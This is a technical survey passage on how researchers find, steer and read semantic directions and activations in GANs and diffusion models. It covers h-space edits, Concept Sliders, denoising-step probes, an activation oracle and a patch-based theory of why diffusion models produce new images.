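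Inversion can introduce its own bias. The Progressive GAN tended to reconstruct East Asian faces as Western ones, which Shen and colleagues attribute to differences between the training photographs and the test images. Any later edit, such as aging, is then applied to a face that doesn't match the original. StyleGAN reconstructed faces much better when the search could choose a separate $w$ for each of its 18 layers. The search then has 9,216 numbers to adjust instead of 512, but it can also reach combinations that the mapping network never produces, where a direction learned from ordinary codes may no longer work as expected.

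### What remains in use

There is little evidence that people still use these editing tools. The 2025 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* still presents GANSpace as a way to control a generator, but a description in a survey is only weak evidence that people use it.

These methods have stayed in use longer than the GANs they were developed for. Researchers now look for similar directions in the activations of diffusion models, where they are harder to find. Schaerf reports that StyleGAN's latent space arranges colours by similarity, much as human perception does, but that the latent spaces of the diffusion models in the same comparison do not.

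## Directions in the activations of a diffusion model

Researchers can edit a GAN's picture along a direction by adding a vector to the single short code that generates it. A diffusion model has no such code, only a noisy image $x_t$ that is as large as the picture (or the compressed latent) and changes at every denoising step. Adding a vector to the starting noise $x_T$ tends to distort the picture or change the wrong thing, so researchers have looked for directions inside the denoiser, mostly in h-space, the activations at the bottleneck of the U-Net.

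Real photographs are easier to handle in a diffusion model than in a GAN. DDIM, a deterministic sampler, adds no fresh noise as it runs, so a program can run it backwards from a photograph to find a starting noise that reproduces the photograph almost exactly.

### Shifting half of the update

DDIM computes each state from the previous one as

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

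The left term contains the current estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0$, and the right term puts back the noise that should remain at step $t-1$. Both depend on the predicted noise. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found that shifting the predicted noise by some $\Delta\epsilon$ in both terms left the picture almost unchanged. Since $\hat x_0$ contains the predicted noise with a minus sign, the two shifts nearly cancel:

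$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(-\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\Delta\epsilon.$$

At step 500 of the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, the factor in brackets is −0.9648 + 0.9595 = −0.0053. Shifting only the clean-image term changes it to −0.9648, about 180 times as large in magnitude. Kwon and colleagues therefore shift only that term, and call the method the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp.

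This argument covers only a single step. In an ordinary step, the network's own prediction is multiplied by the same factor, −0.0053, yet a thousand such steps turn noise into a picture. With 50 steps instead of 1,000, the factor near step 500 is −0.11. Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, shifted both terms and still got working edits. The asymmetry strengthens an edit but doesn't seem to be necessary.

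Asyrp makes the shift at the U-Net's bottleneck by adding a vector $\Delta h_t$ to the activations $h_t$. It then runs the rest of the U-Net and uses the altered prediction only in the clean-image term. A small network $f_t$ learns to output $\Delta h_t$ from $h_t$ and the step number, while the diffusion model stays frozen. Most of the network's loss comes from comparing directions in CLIP's vector space, where the change from the original to the edited image should point the same way as the change from "face" to "smiling face". A second term penalises differences between the two images.

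The shifts apply only to the early steps, when the model determines the general content. They stop when $\hat x_0$ is close enough to the original photograph, at an LPIPS of 0.33 for simple edits. LPIPS is a distance between two images, computed with a neural network and meant to match human judgments of similarity. Training $f_t$ uses 1,000 images and 40 denoising steps, and takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. To generate an image with 1,000 steps, the program multiplies each shift by 40/1,000 so that the total shift stays the same.

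### Does one vector work everywhere?

Kwon and colleagues attribute several properties to h-space. The same $\Delta h$ should have the same effect on every image, and that effect should grow in proportion to the size of $\Delta h$. Roughly the same vector should work at every step, and random shifts should leave the picture realistic.

They tested each of these by shifting the activations in h-space and comparing the results with shifts of the predicted noise. A shift optimised to make one person smile also made other people smile, whereas the corresponding shift of the predicted noise distorted their faces. Averaging the shifts for 20 images gave nearly the same edits as the individual shifts, and so did averaging again over all the edited steps. Multiplying the smile shift by a negative number reduced the smile, although the training had used only positive multiples. Adding the shifts for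 two attributes changed both. Random shifts as long as the smile shift caused small, realistic changes to the image when applied in h-space, but severe distortion when applied to the predicted noise.

Nearly all of this evidence is example pictures. The study's numbers come from 80 people who compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. They preferred Asyrp overall in 94.9% of comparisons for ordinary face edits, 76.8% for churches and 63.1% for edits that took faces outside the training data, such as turning them into Pixar characters. These figures show that the edits look good, but not that one vector works everywhere. For their main results, Kwon and colleagues used the shifts that $f_t$ computes separately for each image, because the average shift was less reliable outside the training domain.

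Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Diffusion*, read h-space instead of steering it. They recorded bottleneck activations for different prompts and found them noisy and inconsistent across steps. The activations also varied with the random seed. To isolate the prompt's effect, they compared only runs with the same seed, averaged the differences over seeds, and used a faster type of model from which they needed only the first step. Their results are compatible with Kwon and colleagues' claim about steps, because a vector may make people smile at every step even if the network's own activations for smiling faces change from step to step.

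With these precautions, activations in h-space corresponded to what the model generated. Zeng and colleagues compared male, female and neutral versions of prompts describing people in ten professions. For pilots, the activations for the female version were 0.047 further in cosine distance from the neutral ones than those for the male version were, and 1.7% of the images from neutral prompts showed women. For teachers, the gap was about zero, and 58.3% showed women. Across the ten professions, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was −0.86. This evidence is correlational, but they also ran a small causal test. They averaged the activations for food captions that mentioned square dishes and added the average to a run for "a photo of food", which produced a square plate.

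### Searching without labels

Haas and colleagues searched for directions without CLIP. They first ran principal component analysis on bottleneck activations from many random runs, as GANSpace did for GANs, and found that the leading components work as directions across images.

They also looked for directions specific to one image, using the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to $h_t$. This matrix contains the rate at which each output number changes with each bottleneck number. For small shifts, its leading right singular vector is the unit-length shift of $h_t$ that changes the prediction most. SeFa computes the same thing for a GAN's first step, where the matrix is fixed. In a diffusion model, the matrix depends on the image and the denoising step, so the program must repeat the search for each image.

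Researchers disagree about how good the principal components are. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), a preprint from the group that later studied the geometry of h-space, also applied GANSpace's method to h-space. The resulting directions changed expression, head angle and age, but they severely distorted the images or changed several attributes at once. Both sides rely mainly on pictures, and without a common score it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model and step size.

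*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies Voynov and Babenko's method to shifts in h-space. As in the original method, a second network is trained to identify which shift produced a change.

At first this failed. On handwritten digits, training produced shifts that turned every picture into the same meaningless pattern, which made the shifts easy to recognise. Fixing the length of the vectors, as in a GAN, doesn't reliably prevent this, because the distribution of h-space is unknown and a vector of fixed length can still lead outside it. A penalty on pixel changes didn't help enough either. Zhang and colleagues got usable directions only after adding a discriminator that compared shifted pictures with unshifted ones, so the directions this method finds depend partly on what the discriminator accepts.

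### Measuring changes to the noisy image

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, wanted to edit the noisy image $x_t$ itself. Ordinary distance is a poor guide there, because two changes of equal size can differ completely in what they do to the final picture. They proposed to measure a change by its effect at the bottleneck. Let $J_x$ be the Jacobian of the map from $x_t$ to $h_t$. A small change $v$ to the noisy image moves the bottleneck by $J_x v$, and its length under the pullback metric is the length of that movement:

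$$\|v\|^2_{\text{pb}} = v^{\top} J_x^{\top} J_x\, v.$$

Suppose an image has four pixels and the bottleneck holds only their sum, so that $J_x = (1,1,1,1)$. The changes (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½) both have ordinary length 1. The first brightens every pixel equally and moves the bottleneck by 2, so its pullback length is 2. The second leaves the sum unchanged, so its pullback length is 0. Searching for unit vectors with the greatest pullback length therefore finds the changes that move the bottleneck most.

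These vectors are the right singular vectors of $J_x$. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the latent has 16,384 numbers and the bottleneck has 81,920, so the matrix would have 1.3 billion entries, too many to write out in full. Park and colleagues instead used the power method, which finds the leading singular vectors by repeated multiplication.

To edit a photograph, their program runs DDIM backwards to the starting noise, denoises to a chosen step, finds the vectors there, changes $x_t$ once and lets the run finish. Adding $v$ directly sometimes left noise in the picture, so they passed it through the denoiser:

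$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t+v) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big].$$

A person still has to look at each edited picture to see what a vector does. A vector that curls the hair in one portrait generally won't do so in another, because the Jacobian differs. To transfer the edit, Park and colleagues map $v$ to its effect at the bottleneck, $J_x v$, project that onto the directions available for the second portrait, and map the result back. This assumes that h-space is nearly flat, which they infer from the linearity that Kwon and colleagues observed.

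They also compared the leading bottleneck directions at different steps. The directions were similar throughout the run in models trained on aligned portraits or on flowers, but not in a model trained on ImageNet. Some of the consistency that Kwon and colleagues found may therefore come from the data, since every aligned portrait has the eyes and mouth in about the same place. In Stable Diffusion, the directions depended on the prompt, and similar prompts had similar directions. The 2023 preprint found that a direction in Stable Diffusion could have the same effect on different pictures, such as zooming out, but only if the pictures came from the same prompt.

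Zhang and colleagues object that averaging such local directions does not produce a general direction for many interesting attributes, and that strong edits require recomputing the Jacobian repeatedly.

### Directions in the weights

A direction can also be a change to the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a low-rank adaptor (LoRA), which adds a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix:

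$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA.$$

If $W_0$ is 1,280×1,280 and the rank is 4, the adaptor has 10,240 numbers to train instead of 1.6 million. The layer's output for an input $x$ shifts by $\alpha B(Ax)$. This shift always lies in the four-dimensional space that the columns of $B$ span, but its size and direction within that space depend on $x$, unlike those of a fixed vector added to the activations. The user sets the strength $\alpha$ when generating, and a negative value reverses the edit.

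To make an age slider, the training teaches the adapted model $\theta^*$ to predict, for the plain prompt "person", what the original model would predict with an extra push from "young person" to "old person":

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(x,c) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x,c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(x,c_-)\big].$$

An edit defined by a single pair of prompts can also change other attributes. To keep an age edit from changing race, Gandikota and colleagues add the same race name to both prompts and sum the difference between the two predictions over several race names. This tends to cancel whatever the names contribute to both predictions.

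On Stable Diffusion XL, they compared sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture through the model's cross-attention. The CLIP gain is how much better the picture matches a description of the edit after editing. A lower LPIPS means the edit changed the picture less.

| Edit | CLIP gain, Prompt-to-Prompt | CLIP gain, slider | LPIPS, Prompt-to-Prompt | LPIPS, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
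| Age | 1.10 | 3.93 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 5.59 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Rusty | 7.67 | 7.60 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The LPIPS values are low partly because the adaptor is off for the early steps, so the original model sets the layout before the edit begins.

Pairs of images can replace the prompts when an edit is hard to describe. A slider trained on pairs with small and large eyes enlarged the eye area by 175%, close to the 184% in the training pairs, with an LPIPS of 0.06. Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion, which teach a model new concepts from example images, enlarged it by 97% and 81% and changed much more of the picture. Gandikota and colleagues also used image pairs to transfer individual StyleGAN style channels to a diffusion model, and report that more than 50 sliders can act together without degrading the output.

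A slider shows that age can be controlled, but it is weaker evidence of how the original model represents age, because training creates the direction for that purpose. A program could also evaluate the target formula without an adaptor, using extra passes through the model at each step. *FreeSliders* (2025) develops such a training-free version.

### Learned interventions on activations

Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, present a toolkit that brings methods from language-model research to image generators. One of these, LoReFT, learns an edit confined to a small subspace of an activation $a$:

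$$a' = a + R^{\top}(Wa + b - Ra).$$

$R$ has only a few rows, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and $Ra$ gives the activation's coordinates along them. The edit replaces these coordinates with learned ones, $Wa+b$, and leaves the rest of $a$ unchanged.

Prakash and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles, and applied it to the cross-attention activations of SDXL-Turbo, a four-step model. The best location for the edit depended on the prompt. An edit in the shrinking half of the U-Net gave Simba spectacles, while the expanding half worked best for Jack Sparrow, and other prompts remained difficult. The Jack Sparrow edit lowered the picture's CLIP score from 0.32 to 0.25 and moved the output further from the original than edits elsewhere, so it apparently changed a good deal besides the eyes.

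The second test, like the first, was a proof of concept. They computed a steering direction in a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained a small network to translate that model's bottleneck activations into those of the original model, and used the translated direction to steer the original. In one example, they steered "a photo of a child" towards sadness. The two models share most of their weights, so the untranslated direction might have worked as well, and the two example prompts aren't enough to show whether it would.

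### What the bottleneck leaves out

H-space holds only part of a picture's content. When Haas and colleagues replaced the bottleneck activations from one portrait's run with those from another, the swap changed the person's gender but left the background as it was. The output also depends on $x_t$ through the skip connections, which bypass the bottleneck. Kwon and colleagues likewise note that Asyrp mostly edits the main object and seldom changes the overall style or peripheral objects.

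The bottleneck is still a good place to intervene. Kwon and colleagues got worse results from other layers, and Jeong, Kwon and Uh transferred the content of one image into another by combining their bottleneck activations (*Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, 2024). But the name "bottleneck" can suggest more compression than there is. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the bottleneck has only 8×8 positions, but it has 1,280 channels, so it holds five times as many numbers as the latent that enters the network.

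Style can be readable from a model's activations even when editing them rarely changes it. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that pictures by different artists form separate clusters in the h-space of a latent diffusion model, at every noise level it examined. Asyrp, which edits h-space, rarely changed style, perhaps because the later layers take much of that information from the skip connections. The two results come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable.

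Schaerf's comparison with StyleGAN suggests that colour is another weak point. According to *ColorwAI* (2024), a study of recolouring textile designs with both kinds of model, it is still under discussion whether diffusion models have a suitable semantic latent space. Edits in h-space work best on faces, and Haas and colleagues got weaker results on churches and bedrooms. It is therefore safer to call h-space a semantic space for the main object in aligned pictures than to call it the model's semantic space.

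### Models without a bottleneck

Work on h-space continues. For example, *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) combines Asyrp with local geometry. But a diffusion transformer (DiT) has no bottleneck. The vector that sets the scale and shift in each DiT block is compact and affects the whole image, but it contains no information about the partly denoised image.

Most of the methods above would run on a DiT, since researchers can add a vector to the residual stream after any block or compute a Jacobian up to that block. No single layer has replaced the bottleneck, so they have to choose the block by experiment. In an MM-DiT, they must also choose between the image tokens and the text tokens.

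Directions in the weights avoid part of this choice, because training can spread an adaptor over many layers. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains an adaptor on a few before-and-after pictures to switch the lights in a scene on or off. It then runs the model with the adaptor at strengths $+s$ and $-s$ and obtains a signed direction from the two velocity predictions. This direction is in the model's output and covers only one operation, and it gives little evidence about which internal part represents light.

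The geometric approach can also work without a bottleneck. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a metric pulled back through the whole deterministic sampling run, which measures a change to the noisy image by its effect on the finished picture. For samplers that add noise, the paper instead compares the distributions of pictures that two noisy images could lead to. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) also derives a metric for the noisy images from a trained model, without training another network. Researchers increasingly look inside the transformer by training sparse autoencoders on its residual stream at a chosen block, which yields a dictionary of many directions.

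## What is decided at each denoising step

A vector that edits a picture at one denoising step may do nothing at another. Kwon and colleagues applied their h-space edits only in the early, noisy steps, because those steps determine the general content. To find out when a property becomes fixed, researchers either train a probe for it on the activations at a given step, or intervene at that step and check whether the finished picture changes.

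Probes and interventions can give different answers about when a property is decided. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole picture, so a powerful enough predictor could in principle work out every detail before the first step. How early a probe succeeds therefore depends on how easily it can extract the property, and how late an intervention succeeds depends on its strength and on what it changes. A probe may predict early that a dog will be on the left while an edit could still move it to the right. It may also be that no edit the researcher tries changes the dog's colour, yet the probe can't predict that colour because the activations hold it in a form the probe can't use.

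Switching the prompt partway through a run is a simple intervention that requires no access to the activations. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started runs with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person". They then used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to check whether the person looked old. Repeating this at different steps and with different random seeds gives the probability that a concept added at a given step will appear in the picture.

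The study covered about 800 concept descriptions and five models, including both U-Nets and transformers. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added to the prompt early, as did unusual combinations such as a horse in a living room. Age and gender could be added as late as the middle of the run. Rectified-flow models stopped responding to new concepts sooner than ordinary diffusion models did.

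After a switch, the new prompt stays in place for all the remaining steps. The test therefore finds the latest step when switching prompts can still add a concept, which may not be the step that contributes most to producing it.

### Depth and the main object

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) combined probing with intervention on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617, excluding those that were corrupted, offensive or without depth, such as comic art. They used one existing network to mark the most conspicuous object in each finished picture and another to estimate the depth of every pixel. They then trained separate linear probes for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each step to predict these labels from the layer's output, using 246 pictures for training and 371 for testing.

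The object masks were scored with the Dice coefficient, $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, which gives partial overlaps higher scores than IoU does (an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.67). The probes reached 0.84 at step 5 and only 0.85 at step 15, while the depth error fell from 0.53 to 0.47. On a copy of the network with random weights, the best probes had a Dice coefficient of 0.30 for objects and an error of 0.95 for depth, so most of the accuracy came from what the model had learned.

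In one example, the probe outlined the main object at step 2, when the object-finding network found nothing in the decoded picture. However, Chen and colleagues decoded the noisy latent. Decoding the estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0$, would have been a stricter comparison, because much of the noise has been removed from it.

For the causal test, they shifted an object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically in 512-pixel-wide pictures. During the first five steps, they used gradient descent to adjust the activations in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's expanding half until the probe predicted the shifted mask. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. The median Dice coefficient between the shifted mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69. The original pictures scored 0.46 against the same masks, because a large object still overlaps its shifted outline.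 Shifting the depth map in the first three steps lowered the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63.

The model therefore uses the information that the probes detect. Extending the edits beyond these steps changed almost nothing, which suggests that the model fixes the position of the main object in about the first third of the denoising process.

### Composition early, style in the middle

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, compared early, middle and late interventions on the same model, which they ran for 50 steps. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the first, middle and last steps, and labelled each sparse feature with the objects that usually appear where it is active. They used these labels to predict where the objects named in a new prompt would appear.

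At the first step, the masks predicted from the bottleneck had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. Some of this overlap may be chance, since a random mask covering 30% of a picture has an IoU of about 0.18 with an object of the same size. By the middle of denoising, the masks were nearly as accurate as at the end.

To place an object in one quarter of the picture, Tinaz and colleagues added the directions of the object's features in that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes at every position. They counted a style edit as a success if the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels increased by any amount.

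| Stage of the run | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Change to the picture from the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.385 |
| Late | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.114 |

Late edits put the object in the correct quarter about as often as chance would (25%), so they had no effect on position. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, and late ones changed only fine texture. The criterion for style was lenient, since even in the middle stage similarity rose by only 0.021 on average.

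The position edits also differed in strength, at 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage. These numbers aren't directly comparable because each stage has its own autoencoder, but stronger edits might have moved some objects later in the run. However, the middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures without moving anything. In one case, adding "book" features at the top left turned a teacup there into a book, while the large book that filled most of the scene stayed where it was.

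The layout was thus both readable and changeable at the first step, so a probe can detect a property before it becomes fixed. The results on style are consistent with those of Sammani and colleagues, who had to add a style to the prompt early. A style added early stays in the prompt during the middle steps, and adding a feature's direction to the activations may have a stronger effect than adding a few words to the prompt.

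### A language model that answers questions about activations

A linear probe can predict only the property labeled in its training data. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, built the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), which takes questions in English about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an MM-DiT with 24 blocks. The DAO adapts a technique in which one language model learns to answer questions about another's activations.

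After each block, this model holds 1,024 image tokens of 1,536 numbers each. A small convolutional network arranges them in a 32×32 grid, shrinks the grid to 8×8 and outputs 64 vectors, each the same length as a token vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language model inside the oracle. Llama receives these vectors before the question, in place of 64 ordinary tokens. Training adjusts the convolutional network and a low-rank adaptor on Llama so that the oracle gives the right answers, but leaves the image generator unchanged.

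The training data came from 500,000 prompts, each with one picture. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote about 2.5 million questions and answers. Some questions cover things the prompt states, and the rest cover details it leaves open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is only "capital letter a". A filter removed many questions whose answers GPT-5.6 Luna could guess from the wording alone. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28-step run.

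They tested the oracles on 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions of each kind. For comparison, a vision-language model of similar size answered the same questions from the decoded $\hat x_0$. The table gives the percentage of answers at step 6 that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged correct.

| Input | Details stated in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
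| Oracle with another picture's activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision-language model with decoded $\hat x_0$ | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge in the main evaluation, also ranked the oracle first at all three steps. The two judges agreed on more than 90% of the oracle's answers.

### What the oracle could guess

The oracle can draw on what Llama learned in training about the world and about what this generator tends to draw. Without any activations, it still answered 36% of the open questions correctly. Shuffling the activations is a more informative control, because the oracle then receives its usual kind of input, but from the wrong picture. This reduced its accuracy on open questions from 66.6% to 37.5%, so about 29 percentage points depend on having the right picture's activations.

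This doesn't prove that the activations contain the detail itself, because they also carry information about the prompt, from which the oracle could predict the detail. If it can decode "chef" from the activations, for example, it can predict a white jacket. Shuffling removes both the prompt information and the visual details, so it can't show which the oracle used.

Yamamoto and colleagues therefore gave the prompt alone to an ordinary Llama, and both the prompt and the decoded $\hat x_0$ to the vision-language model. These baselines answered roughly 80–90% of the questions about stated details, but the oracle did better on the open questions at every step, which is good evidence that it uses more than the prompt. However, neither baseline had been trained on the 2.5 million answers, so neither had learned how this generator usually fills in what a prompt leaves out. A stricter control would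 swap activations between two runs with the same prompt and different starting noise.

Accuracy on the open questions also varied by topic. Layout, lighting, viewpoint and the presence of objects were almost as readable at step 6 as at step 21. Answers about material and colour improved sharply between steps 6 and 13, while answers about the number of objects did so between steps 13 and 21. Texture, clothing and hair, and the exact type of an object also became much more readable over the run.

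A small improvement may mean that the model determines a property early, or only that the questions are easy to guess. Questions about presence, for example, usually have a yes-or-no answer. Running the shuffled control separately for each topic would help distinguish these explanations. Low accuracy may mean either that the information is missing or that the oracle cannot extract it.

Sammani and colleagues found that a colour word had to enter the prompt early to take effect, but the oracle could read colour well only at later steps. The model may fix colour early in a form the oracle can't extract. Alternatively, a colour word added late may fail because the partly denoised picture already contains large areas of another colour, even though the exact shades are not yet settled.

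Each oracle worked best near the step it had trained on and worse at distant ones, which suggests that the form of the activations changes during the run. The oracles read only the image tokens. In independent work that Yamamoto and colleagues discuss, Dahary and colleagues (2026) found that the text tokens of an MM-DiT also contain a lot of information about the final picture at early steps. The Dahary study used only pictures of a single person.

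### Steering through the oracle

A program can trace the oracle's answers back through the activations with gradients, and so can train the generator to change them. For a pencil sketch, one question is "What medium is the image made in?", with "Pencil." as the desired answer $a^+$ and "Photography." as the undesired answer $a^-$. A low-rank adaptor on the generator then learns to minimise

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(\ell(a^+)-\ell(a^-))}\big),$$

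averaged over three questions. Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the oracle gives an answer after reading block 20 at step 6. A second term keeps its answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the original ones.

The comparison covered eight attributes, with 32 prompts for each. A stronger adaptor changes more of the picture, so Yamamoto and colleagues set limits on the average change, measured by DreamSim, a learned distance similar in purpose to LPIPS. They reported each method's best success rate within each limit.

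| Limit on image change | Trained through the vision-language model | Concept Sliders | Trained through the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.566 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.758 | 0.812 |

The oracle's lead over Concept Sliders is large only at the tightest limit. For watercolour, the oracle scored 0.84 to the sliders' 0.19 at that limit, but 0.91 to their 1.00 at the next. The study tried six strengths for the oracle's adaptors and only four for the sliders, each double the last, so it may have missed slider strengths that would have scored better within the tightest limit. It also chose the strengths on the same prompts it used for the final scores.

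Training against an oracle can fool it without changing the picture as intended. In this experiment the pictures did change, so the oracle's answers are connected to activations that affect the output. The adaptor was active in all 28 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that step 6 determines the style.

### Which components matter

Gradients through the oracle can also rank the generator's parts. Yamamoto and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as one with a red door and one with a blue door. Let $M$ be the log-probability of the oracle's answer for the first picture minus that of its answer for the second. The score of component $c$ is

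$$\big(w_c^{\text{red}} - w_c^{\text{blue}}\big)\cdot \bar g_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the component's output in each run and $\bar g_c$ is a weighted average of the gradient of $M$ with respect to that output, at 32 points between the two runs. The score estimates how far patching this component would move the oracle's answer, and it avoids running a separate patching experiment for each of the 1,375 components. These were mainly the feed-forward layers and the contributions of individual attention heads.

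The ranking was checked by actual patching, which replaced the outputs of the top components in one run with those from the other run at every step. Patching four components switched the attribute in 56% of pairs, and patching 32 switched it in 86%. The corresponding rates were 33% and 60% for a ranking based on the vision-language model, and 8% and 13% for random components.

Some of the top components, especially the feed-forward layer in the first block, scored highly for every attribute. Patching them may therefore transfer much of the other picture along with the colour of its door. A more specific test used adaptors trained on only eight components. The success rate was 34% with the attribute's own top eight, 17% with the top eight for a different attribute and 8% with eight random ones. The ranking therefore includes some components that matter for a particular attribute and others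 that matter for almost everything. Attention heads contributed a smaller share of the scores through text tokens as the run went on, which suggests that the model relies less on the prompt in later steps.

All these results come from a single generator and one training run per oracle. Language models scored them, and no humans have checked the scores.

### Why an ideal denoiser would only copy

Reading and steering show when properties become fixed, but they don't explain how repeated denoising can produce a new picture. The training loss seems to rule it out. Given a noisy image $x_t$ and training images $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$, the estimate of the clean image with the lowest expected squared error is

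$$\hat x_0 = \sum_i w_i\,x^{(i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

A network that minimised its loss perfectly would predict the clean image as a weighted average of the training images, with the largest weights on those closest to the noisy image $x_t$ (after scaling). Each step moves $x_t$ towards those images, which increases their weights further, until a single training image has almost all the weight. The network could therefore only reproduce its training images.

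Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain new pictures by two constraints that prevent a convolutional network from reaching this ideal. The first is locality, which means that the output at a pixel depends only on the pixels around it. The other is translation symmetry: the network applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output. They derived the best possible denoiser under both constraints. At pixel $p$ it computes

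$$\hat x_0(p) = \sum_q w_q(p)\,q_{\text{centre}}, \qquad w_q(p) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_{t,\Omega_p}-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,q\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right),$$

where $x_{t,\Omega_p}$ is the square patch of the noisy image around $p$, and $q$ runs over all patches of that size from any position in any training image. The formula is the same as before, except that it compares patches instead of whole images and makes a separate comparison for each pixel.

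Their simplest example has two training images, one all black (−1 at every pixel) and one all white (+1). The weight of white is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,S/(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the noisy pixel values that the denoiser compares. If $S = 0.3$, the weight is 0.70 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ and 0.997 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$. The ideal denoiser sums over the whole picture, so $S$ is the same for every pixel and the picture turns entirely black or entirely white. With 3×3 patches, each pixel has its own $S$, and different regions can turn different colours. In the finished picture, each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, a condition that a vast number of black-and-white patterns meet.

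With real training images, the result is a mosaic of patches from different pictures. Translation symmetry alone would allow only shifted copies of whole training images, and locality alone would keep every patch at its original position.

### How well the formula predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on networks trained on small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They had to fit only the patch size at each step. In the trained networks, the area that influences a pixel shrank from large in the early steps to less than about five pixels across in the late ones. When the formula and the network started from the same noise, the median $r^2$, the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and the architecture.

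The formula reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Because the patches are so small in the late steps, one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

For faces, a version without translation symmetry, in which patches stay at their original positions, fitted a U-Net better. A U-Net can use the whole picture, including its borders, to compute each pixel, so its output can depend on where the pixel is. The symmetric version was a better fit for the other type of network tested, a ResNet, which can use at most 17×17 of the 32×32 pixels to compute each one.

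The fit is weaker for networks with self-attention, which isn't limited to nearby pixels. For one such U-Net, the median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. The network often produced a coherent object where the formula produced a jumble of patches. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that probes for depth and the main object did worse on convolutional layers than on self-attention layers. Stable Diffusion and Flux use attention throughout and also respond to text, so the formula can't fully describe them.

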